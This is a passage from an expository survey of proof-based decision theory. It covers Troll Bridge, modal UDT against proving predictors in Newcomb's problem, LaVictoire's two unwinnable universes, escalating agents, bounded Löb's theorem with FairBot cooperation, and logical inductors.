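Inserting other agents into the problem, as in the optimality theorem, comes close to removing those links. An agent could search for proofs about what happens to any program that takes a given action, instead of proofs about itself. Benson-Tilsen considered this and agreed that it would evaluate actions correctly in universes that respond only to the action taken. But he wanted to study agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction. Ordinary code doesn't mark where the agent's choice enters the universe, so the agent must first work out which parts of the universe depend on its choice. An agent that searches for proofs about its own action does this automatically.

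In Troll Bridge, such a method would leave an agent using PA uncertain about crossing, because PA can't prove that PA is consistent. An agent that acts only on proofs would still have good reason to stay off the bridge. Demski accepts this and objects only to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up.

Some commenters defended even that certainty. One said the agent reasons roughly that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that risking the queen forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only bad players risk their queen, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. The player counts the move as evidence of incompetence before working out what it leads to. Demski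 later conceded that expecting further mistakes after a move that looks bad can be sensible. It is an error only if the move looks bad solely because of those expected mistakes.

Another commenter suggested that the PA agent's conclusion is correct for an observer but wrong for the agent itself, which seems right to me.

An observer who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But an agent that is still deciding should consider only what crossing would cause.

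Demski thought that a version with probabilities makes the fault harder to excuse, because an agent that weighs risks doesn't need proof that the bridge is safe. This agent has its own chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise it picks the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays off the bridge if the two are tied. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The agent's probabilities are consistent with logic, so it is certain of everything it can prove.

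Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, and suppose it crosses. It can't have crossed for the expected payoff, since staying off yields 0. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, and it stays off the bridge. The same argument works for any loss, however small. If the explosion yielded −0.000001, the agent would still give up a payoff of 10 to avoid it.

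One commenter expected an agent with reasonable doubts about logic to estimate a 99 percent chance of safety and cross. Demski answered that a proof removes such doubts, so the agent becomes certain of the conclusion once it finds the argument from Löb's theorem.

This leaves designers of such agents in what Demski calls a catch-22. The chicken rule protects agents from spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but exposes them to Troll Bridge. In the comments, Demski argued that any agent whose expectations always follow what it can prove about its actions will fail to cross. Demski preferred to let an agent learn from experience what its actions lead to, and to require accurate predictions only for the actions it takes. An agent that had safely crossed many similar bridges could then expect to cross this one safely, even if that expectation conflicted with a proof.

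## Predictors that prove instead of simulating

The optimality theorem covers only fair problems, so it does not establish how well modal UDT does against the proving predictor. This predictor fills the opaque box if and only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes (□a1). An agent that always one-boxes gets $1,000,000, while modal UDT gets at most $1,000.

### An empty box either way

Suppose modal UDT uses PA and lists one-boxing first.

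| World | Is □a1 true? | The proof the agent acts on | Agent | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | "one-boxing brings $1,001,000" | one-boxes | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | yes | "two-boxing brings $1,001,000" | two-boxes | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | no | "two-boxing brings $1,001,000" | two-boxes | $1,000 |
| 3 | no | "one-boxing brings $1,000,000" | one-boxes | $0 |
| 4 and up | no | none | default | $0 or $1,000 |

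At world 1, the predictor fills the box because the agent one-boxes at world 0, the only world that world 1 sees. The agent two-boxes and gets $1,001,000. At world 2, "two-boxing brings $1,001,000" is therefore still provable, so the agent two-boxes again, but the box is empty because PA no longer proves that the agent one-boxes. At world 3, the agent one-boxes, which brought $1,000,000 at world 0, and gets nothing.

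From world 4 up, the agent has no proof to act on. PA can't prove that two-boxing brings $1,000, because at world 1 it brought $1,001,000, or that one-boxing brings nothing, because at world 0 it brought $1,000,000. The agent therefore falls back on its default, which is the answer Fallenstein and Soares got from their program.

The box is empty whichever default the designer chose. An agent that defaults to two-boxing gets $1,000, while one that defaults to one-boxing one-boxes and gets nothing. PA+3 can prove that the second agent one-boxes, since the agent does so at every world from 3 up, but the predictor uses only PA.

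Listing two-boxing first leads to a different kind of failure:

| World | Is □a1 true? | The proof the agent acts on | Agent | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | "two-boxing brings $1,001,000" | two-boxes | $1,001,000 |
| 1 | no | "two-boxing brings $1,001,000" | two-boxes | $1,000 |
| 2 | no | "one-boxing brings $1,001,000" | one-boxes | $0 |
| 3 and up | no | "one-boxing brings nothing" | one-boxes | $0 |

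This agent never uses its default. It one-boxes because it has proved that one-boxing brings nothing and has no proof about what two-boxing brings. Modal UDT missed the prize in the two-door problem because of the same preference for a provably bad result over an unknown one.

Facing FairBot is the same decision problem, so FairBot defects against modal UDT. However, FairBot's own rule works in Newcomb's problem. An agent following it one-boxes if PA proves that the opaque box is full, and otherwise two-boxes. Against the proving predictor, its equation is a1 ↔ □□a1, and the solution is ⊤, so it provably one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. It gets the same amount from the simulating predictor. But it also one-boxes when the box is full no matter what anyone does, and so forgoes $1,000.

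Modal UDT's trouble comes largely from how the predictor treats an agent it can't prove anything about. The generous predictor leaves the box full unless PA proves that the agent two-boxes. If modal UDT with PA lists one-boxing first, it one-boxes at world 0 and two-boxes from world 1 up. PA then can't prove that the agent two-boxes, so the agent gets $1,001,000. If it lists two-boxing first, it takes its default action from world 4 up, but the box is full, so it gets at least $1,000,000.

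### Changing the strength of the proofs

A stronger predictor might seem likely to succeed where PA fails. Suppose the predictor fills the box if PA+m proves that the agent one-boxes, with m at least 1, while modal UDT still uses PA and lists one-boxing first.

At worlds 0 to m, PA+m is inconsistent, so the predictor proves that the agent one-boxes, and it fills the box whatever the agent does. The agent one-boxes at world 0, then two-boxes at worlds 1 to m and gets $1,001,000 at each. At world m+1 it therefore still has a proof that two-boxing brings $1,001,000, so it two-boxes again. But the predictor is now consistent, and because the agent two-boxed at world m, it cannot prove that the agent one-boxes, so it leaves the box empty. At world m+2 the agent one-boxes and gets nothing, and from world m+3 onward it takes its default action.

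The predictor fills the box in reality only if PA+m proves that the agent one-boxes, which requires the agent to one-box at every world from m up. The agent two-boxes at worlds m and m+1, so there is no such proof. Raising m only adds worlds where two-boxing is the better choice. Against PA+100, for example, the agent two-boxes at worlds 1 to 101.

Strengthening the agent doesn't help either. If modal UDT uses PA+1 against a predictor that uses PA, and lists one-boxing first, it one-boxes at worlds 0 and 1, two-boxes at worlds 2 and 3, one-boxes at world 4, and takes its default from world 5 up. This is the earlier run, one world later. The order of search still matters:

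| Agent | Predictor | One-boxing listed first | Two-boxing listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | PA | default, $0 or $1,000 | one-boxes, $0 |
| PA | PA+m | default, $0 or $1,000 | one-boxes, $0 |
| PA+1 | PA | default, $0 or $1,000 | two-boxes, $1,000 |

In the bottom right entry, the agent two-boxes at worlds 0 and 1, so □a1 is false from world 1 up. PA+1 can therefore prove that the predictor will find no proof of one-boxing and that the box is empty. Two-boxing then brings $1,000 and one-boxing brings nothing, so the agent two-boxes. It is right about the prediction, but it gets $999,000 less than an agent that one-boxes unconditionally.

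### Agent Simulates Predictor

Gary Drescher had described this trap in a problem now called Agent Simulates Predictor. In his version, quoted in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power instead of simulating the agent in detail. The agent can simulate the predictor completely. Once it has done so, it regards the contents of the box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this and leaves the box empty, so the agent's extra computing power seems to hurt it.

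*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works out two cases where each side has one advantage. One side has more computing power, meaning it can search through proofs of any length. The other considers only proofs up to some large length N but has stronger axioms, those of ZFC (standard set theory), which prove that PA is sound.

In the first case, the agent has the stronger axioms and the limited search. Like modal UDT, it goes through the payoffs from best to worst, looking for proofs about each one.

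1. The agent's search is finite, so PA can prove what the agent does by writing out its whole run step by step.
2. ZFC can prove this general fact about the agent in few steps. It also knows that PA proves only true things. So ZFC has a short proof that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it one-boxes.
3. The agent therefore finds a proof that one-boxing brings $1,000,000.
4. It finds no proof of anything better. If it had a proof that two-boxing brings $1,001,000, it would two-box, and the predictor would have to have proved something false.

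The agent one-boxes, the predictor finds the proof, and the box is full. A commenter pointed out that writing out the run takes more symbols than estimated in the post, because each step has to describe the contents of the agent's memory. This doesn't affect the result, since the predictor in this case can read proofs of any length.

The second case swaps the two sides, so the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N and the agent searches PA proofs without limit. Because the predictor's search is finite, PA can prove its outcome. If the predictor predicts one-boxing, PA proves that two-boxing brings $1,001,000, and the agent two-boxes. If it predicts two-boxing, PA proves that two-boxing brings $1,000 and proves no higher payoff for either action, so the agent again two-boxes. A short ZFC proof covers both possibilities, so the predictor proves that the agent two-boxes and leaves the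 box empty. In a comment, cousin_it noted that this is very close to a model from 2011.

According to another comment, one could defend two-boxing in the second case because the agent's axioms don't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The comment still expressed concern that PA proves one-boxing brings $0 but not that it brings $1,000,000. According to the comment, it would be less troubling if the agent could prove neither payoff, or had a spurious proof of both.

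Knowing that the predictor is consistent is not enough. The predictor uses only PA, and the modal agent with PA+1 has PA's consistency among its axioms, but the agent still fails in both search orders. The successful agent in the first case can also prove "if I one-box, the predictor will prove that I one-box". This is easy when the search is finite, because anyone can check the whole search, including the parts that find nothing. Modal UDT's search has no end, and PA usually can't confirm that the search finds nothing, so the agent can one-box without PA being able to prove it, as happens at world 3 in the first table.

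Some doubt that an agent should be expected to win when its predictor is much weaker than it is. In a later discussion, one participant recalled a joke about a "predictor" whose only instruction is to defect, followed by a comment that it defects only because it knows its opponent will. An agent can't be blamed for failing to make such a program cooperate, since the program doesn't respond to anything. The proving predictor does respond, and constant one-boxers get their million from it. But there is no obvious point at which a predictor becomes too weak to count as one.

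### Two universes that no theory wins

The agent with FairBot's rule succeeds against the proving predictor, so modal UDT's failure there could be a fault of modal UDT alone. Patrick LaVictoire found a limit that applies to every modal decision theory. The example that shows it, which Marcello Herreshoff helped work out, has two universes, two actions (a and ¬a) and two outcomes (good and bad).

- In the first universe, the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent takes action a (□a).
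- In the second, the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent takes the other action (□¬a).

Each universe is easy to win on its own. An agent that always takes a wins the first, and an agent that always takes ¬a wins the second. The first universe is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that relies on proofs and an agent that cares only about the million.

No modal decision theory gets the good outcome in both universes. A modal decision theory refers to outcomes only inside boxes, and every boxed formula is true at world 0, so it takes the same action there in both universes. If that action is a, then ¬a is false at world 0 in the second universe, so PA doesn't prove ¬a and the outcome there is bad. If the action is ¬a, then a is false at world 0 in the first universe, so PA doesn't prove a and the outcome there is bad.

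LaVictoire's own proof of this uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA can prove that if PA is inconsistent, the theory takes the same action in both universes. If the theory won in both, PA would prove that the theory takes a in the first and ¬a in the second, and hence that PA is consistent.

Modal UDT with PA loses in one of the two universes. If it lists a first, it provably takes a in the first universe and wins. In the second universe, it takes a at worlds 0 and 1 and ¬a from world 2 up. So it takes the action that the predictor rewards, but it loses because PA can't prove that it does.

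Every modal decision theory also fails on an evil problem of its own, but a version of modal UDT with stronger axioms solves that problem. Here the same two universes defeat all the theories. Adding axioms doesn't help, because an agent that searches for proofs in PA+n still refers to outcomes only inside boxes. LaVictoire was unhappy about the name "modal UDT" because an algorithm that fails in such simple cases doesn't do what people intuitively want from an updateless decision theory.

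### Does a stronger predictor remove the obstacle?

The proof relies on PA's inability to prove its own consistency, so a commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggested that the result might be avoided if the two universes used a stronger system. If they use PA+100, the step that relied on Gödel's theorem no longer works, because PA+100 proves that PA is consistent. The commenter suggested that an agent could then win in both universes by taking one action if its search for a proof succeeds and the other if it fails. The commenter also made a more general conjecture. Suppose there are N actions and, for each action, one universe that rewards an agent if PA+M proves that the agent takes that action. The conjecture is that some decision theory wins in all N universes if and only if M is at least N − 1.

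Evaluating the two universes world by world, with PA+M as the predictor, shows that the conjecture is wrong. At worlds 0 to M the predictor's system is inconsistent and proves everything, so the outcome is good in both universes whatever the agent does. An agent's action at a world depends only on outcomes at lower worlds, so it acts the same way in both universes at every world up to M+1. To win both, it would have to take a in the first universe and ¬a in the second at every world from M up, which is impossible because its actions at world M are the same in both.

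Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also still applies, now to PA+M. PA+M can prove that if PA+M is inconsistent, the agent takes the same action in both universes. If it also proved that the agent takes a in one and ¬a in the other, it would prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out if PA+M is consistent.

The commenter's suggested agent, which takes a if PA proves that the outcome is good and ¬a otherwise, illustrates the difficulty. With M = 100, it wins in the first universe. In the second, it takes a at worlds 0 to 101, because every lower world has a good outcome, and ¬a from world 102 up. PA+102 could prove that this agent takes ¬a, but the universe depends on what PA+100 proves.

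In LaVictoire's universes, the prizes are the same and the agent learns too late which universe it is in. Suppose instead that the first universe pays $10 or nothing and the second pays $9 or $1. An agent can then take *a* if PA proves that the payoff is $10 or nothing, and ¬*a* otherwise. In the first universe it always takes *a*. In the second it takes *a* only at world 0, since the payoff there is already $9 or $1. PA+1 excludes world 0, so it proves that the agent takes ¬*a* in the second universe. The agent therefore wins in both universes if the predictor uses PA+1 or anything stronger, but still loses in one of them if the predictor uses PA.

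### The escalating agent

Modal UDT uses the same axioms, those of PA, for every proof search. A failed search shows that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, but proofs in the next search still can't assume that PA is consistent.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* studies escalating modal UDT, which goes through the same implications in the same order as modal UDT but moves to a stronger system after each failed search. If the first search uses PA, the second uses PA+1, the third PA+2, and so on. A later search can then assume that the earlier systems are consistent and prove that the earlier searches failed.

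LaVictoire hoped that this agent would behave well if the predictor was stronger than all of its searches. With two actions and three payoffs, the agent makes at most six searches, so it never gets beyond PA+5, and a predictor that uses PA+100 is far above it. Suppose the payoff is a simple function of the agent's action and of what the predictor proves about that action. LaVictoire conjectured that:

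1. the predictor is correct, so that whenever the agent takes an action, the predictor proves that it does;
2. the agent takes the action that pays best on the assumption that the predictor is correct.

Both conjectures are false. In the counterexamples, the agent chooses between a and b, and b always pays 5. The payoff of a depends on whether PA+100 proves that the agent takes b:

| Problem | a, if PA+100 proves b | a, if PA+100 does not prove b | b |
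|---|---|---|---|
| Against the first conjecture | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Against the second conjecture | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In the first problem, a pays 10 only if the predictor mispredicts the agent. The agent first looks for a proof that a pays 10. If it found one, it would take a and get 10, which would mean PA+100 had proved that the agent takes b. PA+100 proves only true statements, so the agent finds no such proof. It then looks for proofs that b pays 10 and that a pays 5, and finds neither. Finally, it finds the trivial proof that b pays 5 and takes b.

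But PA+100 can't prove that the agent takes b, so the first conjecture fails. At worlds 0 to 100, PA+100 is inconsistent and proves b, so a pays 10 there. The agent's first search therefore succeeds at worlds 0 to 101, and the agent takes a. It takes b only at worlds 102 and above. PA+100 doesn't rule out worlds 100 and 101, where the agent takes a.

Newcomb's problem with a PA+100 predictor is another counterexample. With four payoffs, the agent makes up to eight proof searches, all in systems weaker than PA+8. If it lists one-boxing first, it one-boxes at world 0, two-boxes at worlds 1 to 101, and one-boxes from world 102 up. The predictor can't prove that the agent one-boxes, so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets nothing.

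The second counterexample reverses the payoffs of a. It is Fallenstein's penalty problem from the discussion of misleading proofs, with PA+100 in place of PA. An agent that always takes a gets 10, since PA+100 can't prove that it takes b. To prove that a pays 10, the escalating agent would have to prove that if it takes a, PA+100 doesn't prove that it takes b. But at world 0, PA+100 proves everything and the agent takes a, so it gets 0. This makes the first search fail at all higher worlds. The agent alternates between a and b at worlds 0 to 2 and takes b from world 3 up, because it can prove that b pays 5. This time the predictor is right, since PA+3 already proves that the agent takes b. The agent gets only 5, although a would pay 10 with a correct predictor.

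As in the original penalty problem, an agent can do better by using a stronger proof system than the predictor's. If its first search used PA+101 and it listed action a first, it would take a and get 10. It would lose this advantage if the predictor were strengthened to PA+200.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* relies on the fact that every closed formula is settled by some PA+n. This is consistent with no PA+n being safe as a predictor, because the predictor is part of the problem. PA+102 settles what the agent in the first counterexample does, but giving the predictor PA+102 produces a new problem, where the agent takes a at worlds 0 to 103.

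### A predictor that knows which proofs don't exist

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests a different kind of predictor, whose axioms are those of PA plus all true Π1 statements. A Π1 statement has the form "every number has property P", where P can be checked mechanically. "PA does not prove φ" is a Π1 statement because it means that no number is the code of a PA proof of φ.

Every PA+n fails to prove some true statements that no proof exists, but a predictor with all true Π1 statements as axioms can prove them. Modal UDT's action depends on a finite list of questions about whether proofs exist. PA can verify any proof that exists, and if none exists, that fact is a true Π1 statement and so one of the predictor's axioms. The predictor can therefore answer every question on the list and prove which action modal UDT takes. It can do the same for the escalating agent.

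PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if the agent one-boxes, the predictor proves that it one-boxes". The same statement helped the limited-search agent in Agent Simulates Predictor, and it lets modal UDT solve Newcomb's problem. The agent can prove that one-boxing brings $1,000,000, but not that two-boxing brings $1,001,000, because if it could, it would two-box and the predictor would have proved something false. So it one-boxes in either search order and gets the million.

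This predictor also makes LaVictoire's pair of universes winnable. In the first universe, PA proves that taking a leads to the good outcome, and in the second it proves the same about ¬a. A proof that the other action leads to the good outcome would again make the predictor wrong, so modal UDT takes the rewarded action in each universe.

The second conjecture still fails. In its counterexample, the agent has to prove that if it takes a, the predictor doesn't prove b. This requires proving that the predictor is consistent, but neither PA nor any PA+n can prove the consistency of a system that contains all of them. The agent still takes b and gets 5, while an agent that always takes a gets 10.

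No computer program could be such a predictor, because no program can list all the true Π1 statements. A program with a halting oracle could, since a Π1 statement is true exactly when a search for a counterexample never halts. GL's box can't express what this predictor proves. An encoding would need a second, stronger box, as in the logics with several kinds of provability that Pakhomov studied, and the single chain of worlds would no longer be enough to evaluate it.

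## From unlimited proof search to bounded and probabilistic agents

Modal UDT defines an agent that nobody could run on every problem. Each □ in its formulas means that PA has a proof, of any length, of the statement that follows. A program can find any proof that exists by checking all possible proofs in turn, but if there is none it searches forever, and no general method can determine when it should stop. The chain of worlds avoids this search only for problems that consist of modal formulas. In a universe made of ordinary code, the agent needs a halting oracle. Soares and Fallenstein call this "forgivable" because they wanted to define what choosing the best action means, not to supply a practical algorithm.

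Modal UDT also reasons without probabilities. If a universe contains a coin flip, an action may not provably lead to any outcome, and the agent can't treat an unproved statement as likely. An agent that maximized expected utility would need the probability of each outcome given each action. But a deterministic agent that knows its own choice gives every other action probability zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability divides by zero for those actions.

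### Counting symbols

A limit on proof length makes the agent computable. Let □ₖφ mean that PA proves φ in at most k symbols. Only finitely many texts are that short, so a program can check them all and determine whether □ₖφ holds. The search would still be hopelessly slow, since an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ texts of length 100.

The familiar steps of provability logic now have a cost:

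- Combining a proof of A → B with a proof of A gives a proof of B whose length is the sum of the two, plus a constant.
- If A has a proof of k symbols, PA can verify that it does, but the verification may take more than k symbols.
- Applying a general theorem to a particular number k takes roughly as many extra symbols as k has digits, which is proportional to log k.

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) writes E(k) for the length that is always enough for the verification. In a well-designed proof system, E(k) should be roughly proportional to k.

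### Löb's theorem with a limit

The bounded theorem concerns a statement p(k) that contains a number k. Let f(k) be a computable bound that eventually outgrows E(c · log k) for every constant c. Suppose PA proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Then PA proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

Critch follows the nine lines of the original proof while keeping track of proof lengths. Critch chooses a second limit g(k) that outgrows log k but is small enough for E(g(k)) to stay well below f(k). The diagonal lemma gives a statement ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". For large k, the steps together take fewer than f(k) symbols, so PA proves ψ(k) for all large k at once, in a single proof of fixed length. Applying this proof to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, the length needed to write k down.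 The result fits within g(k) only because g(k) grows faster than log k, and p(k) follows.

A bounded FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates. Let p(k) be the statement "this FairBot cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof within the limit, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. The theorem then implies that the two copies cooperate once k is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and all of them at first either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

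The two programs need not be copies or have the same limit. It is enough that each cooperates when it proves that the other does, and extends its limit by an allowance that grows with the length of the other's code. This also covers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, and the agent one-boxes if it finds a proof that the box is full. With large enough limits and allowances, the agent gets its $1,000,000 without either side needing an oracle.

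### Proving that a search failed

In the modal setting, PA can't prove that a search for a proof fails, because that would prove PA's own consistency. If the search is limited to proofs of a certain length, PA can prove that it fails by checking every text up to that length, but this proof may itself be longer than the limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a program that looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects. The program cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and PA would have proved something false. So "This program defects" is true, but every proof of it has more than k symbols. The statement is a bounded relative of Gödel's sentence p, which satisfies p ↔ ¬□p and which PA can't prove at any length.

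This leaves some simple matches undecided. Suppose a program cooperates unless it proves, within k symbols, that its opponent is one particular program. Facing FairBot, it finds no such proof and cooperates. But FairBot cooperates only if it can prove, also within k symbols, that the other program's search fails. In the modal version, FairBot's opponent cooperates exactly if PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, so FairBot defects. Nobody knows whether FairBot cooperates in the bounded version.

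Whether FairBot can find its proof within k symbols depends on how many symbols PA needs to prove that it has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that PA needs at least nᵋ symbols for some ε > 0. Duclaux and colleagues consider it open whether about n symbols are enough. They would be enough if FairBot could find its proof within k symbols.

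PrudentBot uses PA+1 to prove that another program's proof search fails. A bounded agent can instead stay in PA and use a larger search limit than the other program. This doesn't work for two agents if each needs a larger limit than the other.

### Which results carry over

The optimality theorem for agents with limited proofs dates from Easwaran's two-day visit to MIRI in 2014. Fallenstein announced it that year, described its argument as more complicated than the one for modal UDT, and left the details for a later post.

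A simple case shows how such a theorem can work. Let the universe be a program that runs the agent, looks only at the action it returns, and then always halts. PA can prove what each action leads to by writing out the rest of the run. The length of this proof is fixed, except for the digits needed to write the agent's limit. With a large enough limit, the agent therefore finds the proof for the best action without extra axioms. As in the modal case, it can't stop at a proof that falsely assigns a better outcome to some action, because PA proves only true statements.

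Evil problems also exist for bounded agents. For example, a universe can run a copy of the agent with a proof limit of L symbols and reward any action except the one the copy takes. The agent with limit L fails, while an agent with a vastly larger limit can write out the copy's whole search and get the reward. Christiano's explanation that the rival agent thinks longer is literally true in this case.

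| Result for unlimited proofs | Version for limited proofs |
|---|---|
| Löb's theorem | Critch's theorem |
| FairBot cooperates with its copy | true for large enough limits |
| With a suitable axiom, modal UDT is optimal on a fair problem | announced in 2014 without details |
| Modal UDT does as well as a rival it knows (*Improving the modal UDT optimality result*) | no published version known |
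| No modal decision theory wins in both of LaVictoire's universes | no published version known |

Critch suggests that every theorem of GL may have a bounded counterpart. But the chain of worlds doesn't carry over directly, because it can't represent the lengths of proofs.

Researchers have begun to check the bounded results by computer. Duclaux and colleagues proved the bounded form of Löb's theorem in Lean for one concrete proof system. They could show only that E(k) grows no faster than a power of k, but that is enough. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, another Lean project from 2026, covers nine programs that search for bounded proofs about each other. A 2026 library by A. M. Berns formalizes the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, which have no limit on proof length. All three projects concern programs that play each other, and they are relevant to single-agent decisions mainly because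 playing FairBot is the same problem as facing a proving predictor.

### Adding probabilities

Randomness can make an agent computable without relying on proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes programs that simulate their opponents but, with a small probability, act without simulating. Two such programs don't simulate each other forever, because eventually one of them skips the simulation.

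Randomness is also essential in some games. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that deterministic modal agents have no equilibrium in this game, even if the players pick their agents at random. A program can make, at each world, the move that would have won at the world below. Every modal agent's move stops changing at some point up the chain of worlds, so this program beats it from some world on. For any finite set of opponents, freezing the program's rule at a high enough world gives a modal agent that beats them all. However a player randomizes, some finite set of agents has nearly all of the probability, so the other player can win with probability as close to 1 as desired. In an equilibrium, both players would have to win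 with probability close to 1, which is impossible.

The same post also considers agents that themselves randomize. Each agent chooses among finitely many sets of probabilities according to what it can prove about its opponents' probabilities. The probabilities are solutions of polynomial equations, and the agents may consider only whether polynomial inequalities hold between them. PA can prove or disprove every such inequality, so the chain of worlds can still be used. Every game of this kind has an equilibrium. A commenter on the post described modal combat, the study of modal agents playing each other, as "increasingly deprecated" compared with work on logical inductors.

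A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in 2016. They treat the probabilities as prices in a betting market, and require that no efficient trader with limited possible losses can make unlimited gains. Such a program comes to give a probability near 1 to "PA has no contradiction of at most n symbols", even for values of n far beyond what it could check. It can therefore expect a proof search to fail without having proved that it will, which bounded proof search can't do. However, the agent in Demski's probabilistic Troll Bridge still refuses to cross, because a proof makes it certain that crossing would lead to disaster.

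LaVictoire, who had found the two universes that defeat every modal decision theory, later judged that the evidence was against "any deeply useful form of optimality" in modal combat. LaVictoire considered provability logic more restrictive than logical inductors and had moved most of this work to them, keeping modal combat to illustrate a few basic concepts. This judgement doesn't contradict the optimality theorem for fair problems, because it concerns agents that play each other, where an opponent like TrollBot can put any program at a disadvantage.

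### Questions with exact answers

The restrictions of the modal setting make it possible to settle questions completely. *Is there only one FairBot?* conjectured that FairBot is essentially the only agent that cooperates with a copy of itself, never cooperates with a defector, and doesn't test its opponent against third programs. A commenter on the post, working with the AI model Claude, settled the conjecture.

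Let q mean that the opponent cooperates. If the agent's formula has no box inside another box, it can depend only on □q, □¬q and □⊥. If PA is consistent, the agent must defect when PA proves ¬q, and also when PA proves neither q nor ¬q, since the opponent might then defect. The four remaining agents are ⊥, □⊥, □q ∧ ¬□⊥ and □q. Only the last, FairBot, cooperates with a copy of itself.

With nested boxes, the conjecture is false. An agent that cooperates if □□q is true meets all the conditions but isn't FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this agent, because PA+1 can't prove that the agent defects against DefectBot. Questions about bounded agents rarely have such clear answers, since the result may depend on the exact lengths of proofs.

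### Agents that weigh consequences

Several posts from 2026 look for proof-based agents whose reasoning resembles ordinary deliberation. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* defines betrayal as defecting against someone who provably cooperates. A fair player cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent won't betray it. If x means that the fair player cooperates and y means that its opponent does, the rule is x ↔ □(□x → y). This is the FairBot variant discussed earlier, which comes from a suggestion by James Payor that Critch wrote up.

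Mutual cooperation now has a short proof. If the opponent provably cooperates, it provably doesn't betray the fair player, so the fair player cooperates. A fair player therefore never betrays anyone. Its opponent can prove this, and cooperates if it is fair too. The proof uses neither Löb's theorem nor □A → □□A, although showing that this rule is equivalent to FairBot's still requires Löb's theorem. The same steps work for bounded agents, without the expansion function E, if the limit on the inner box is somewhat smaller than the limit on the outer one.

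A more ambitious agent should compare what follows from each of its actions. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the post's author proposed a new version of PrudentBot:

x ↔ □(□x → y) ∧ □(□¬x → ¬y).

The new agent cooperates if its provable cooperation would lead the opponent to cooperate and its provable defection would lead the opponent to defect. The author found that this design fails against FairBot, even though FairBot seems to meet both conditions. At world 0 everything is provable, including that the new agent defects, but FairBot cooperates there. The second condition therefore fails at every higher world, so the new agent defects from world 1 up and FairBot defects from world 2 up.

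As with the original PrudentBot, the agent has to assume PA's consistency inside the simulated situation, not only in the real one. But if the second condition uses PA+1, the agent cooperates both with FairBot and with a program that always cooperates, which a prudent agent should exploit. The second condition holds trivially because, from world 1 up, it is never provable that the agent defects.

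The author then suggested starting from an algorithm with two parts, a "quant" that reports what each action would lead to and a "manager" that chooses an action based on the report. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the manager cooperates only if the quant reports that the opponent will do whatever the agent does. If the quant passes on the first report it proves, consistency matters again, because an inconsistent system could prove several conflicting reports.

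It remains unclear how the quant should express "action a leads to outcome c". Modal UDT uses a → c. The author preferred □a → c, even for an agent without opponents, because the agent's environment contains an implementation of the agent that acts on proofs. The author also suspected this box should include a consistency assumption. The change would not solve the problem posed by LaVictoire's two universes, since the agent would still refer to outcomes only inside boxes.

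Other commenters proposed working with limited proofs from the start. Under *Is there only one FairBot?*, one suggested writing agents as ordinary programs with access to a theorem prover. The prover must always stop and never accept a false statement, but it may miss true ones. It therefore matters a great deal what an agent does when time runs out. In the discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a participant argued that an agent should defect against a cooperator only after proving that it can get away with it. Otherwise a weak reasoner would mistake its failure to find a proof for an opportunity to defect.

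Another participant proposed an agent that keeps searching for a limited time after it proves that mutual cooperation is possible. It defects if this extra search finds a proof that it can defect and still have the opponent cooperate, and otherwise it cooperates. The extra search lets it exploit programs that always cooperate, and the limit lets opponents check that it won't search forever for a way to exploit them. The participant had not yet tested the idea. Two copies of this agent may run into the difficulty that Duclaux and colleagues describe, since each would have to prove that the other's extra search fails, and that proof could be longer than the search.
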